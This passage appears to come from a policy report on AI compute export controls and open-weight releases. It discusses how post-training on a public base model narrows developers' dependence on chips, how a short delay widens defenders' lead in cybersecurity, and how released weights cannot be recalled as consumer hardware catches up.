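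Cutting off chips also limits developers less once a good base model is public. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Z.ai had already published GLM-5.2, so another developer could have tried to make similar improvements without pretraining its own model. That developer would have needed Z.ai's skill and a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, but probably much less compute than training a new model from scratch would take.

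A delay of one to three months would help somewhat in cybersecurity. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. An extra month would lengthen a gap of four to seven months by 14% to 25%. The benefit is less clear in biology, because defenses such as better screening of orders for genetic material could take years to put in place.

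The delay ends when a developer publishes the model's weights. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can often remove the model's safeguards. The hardware needed for a given capability also becomes easier to get. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the organization found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. If that continues, a capability that requires a server in 2026 may require only a home computer in 2027.
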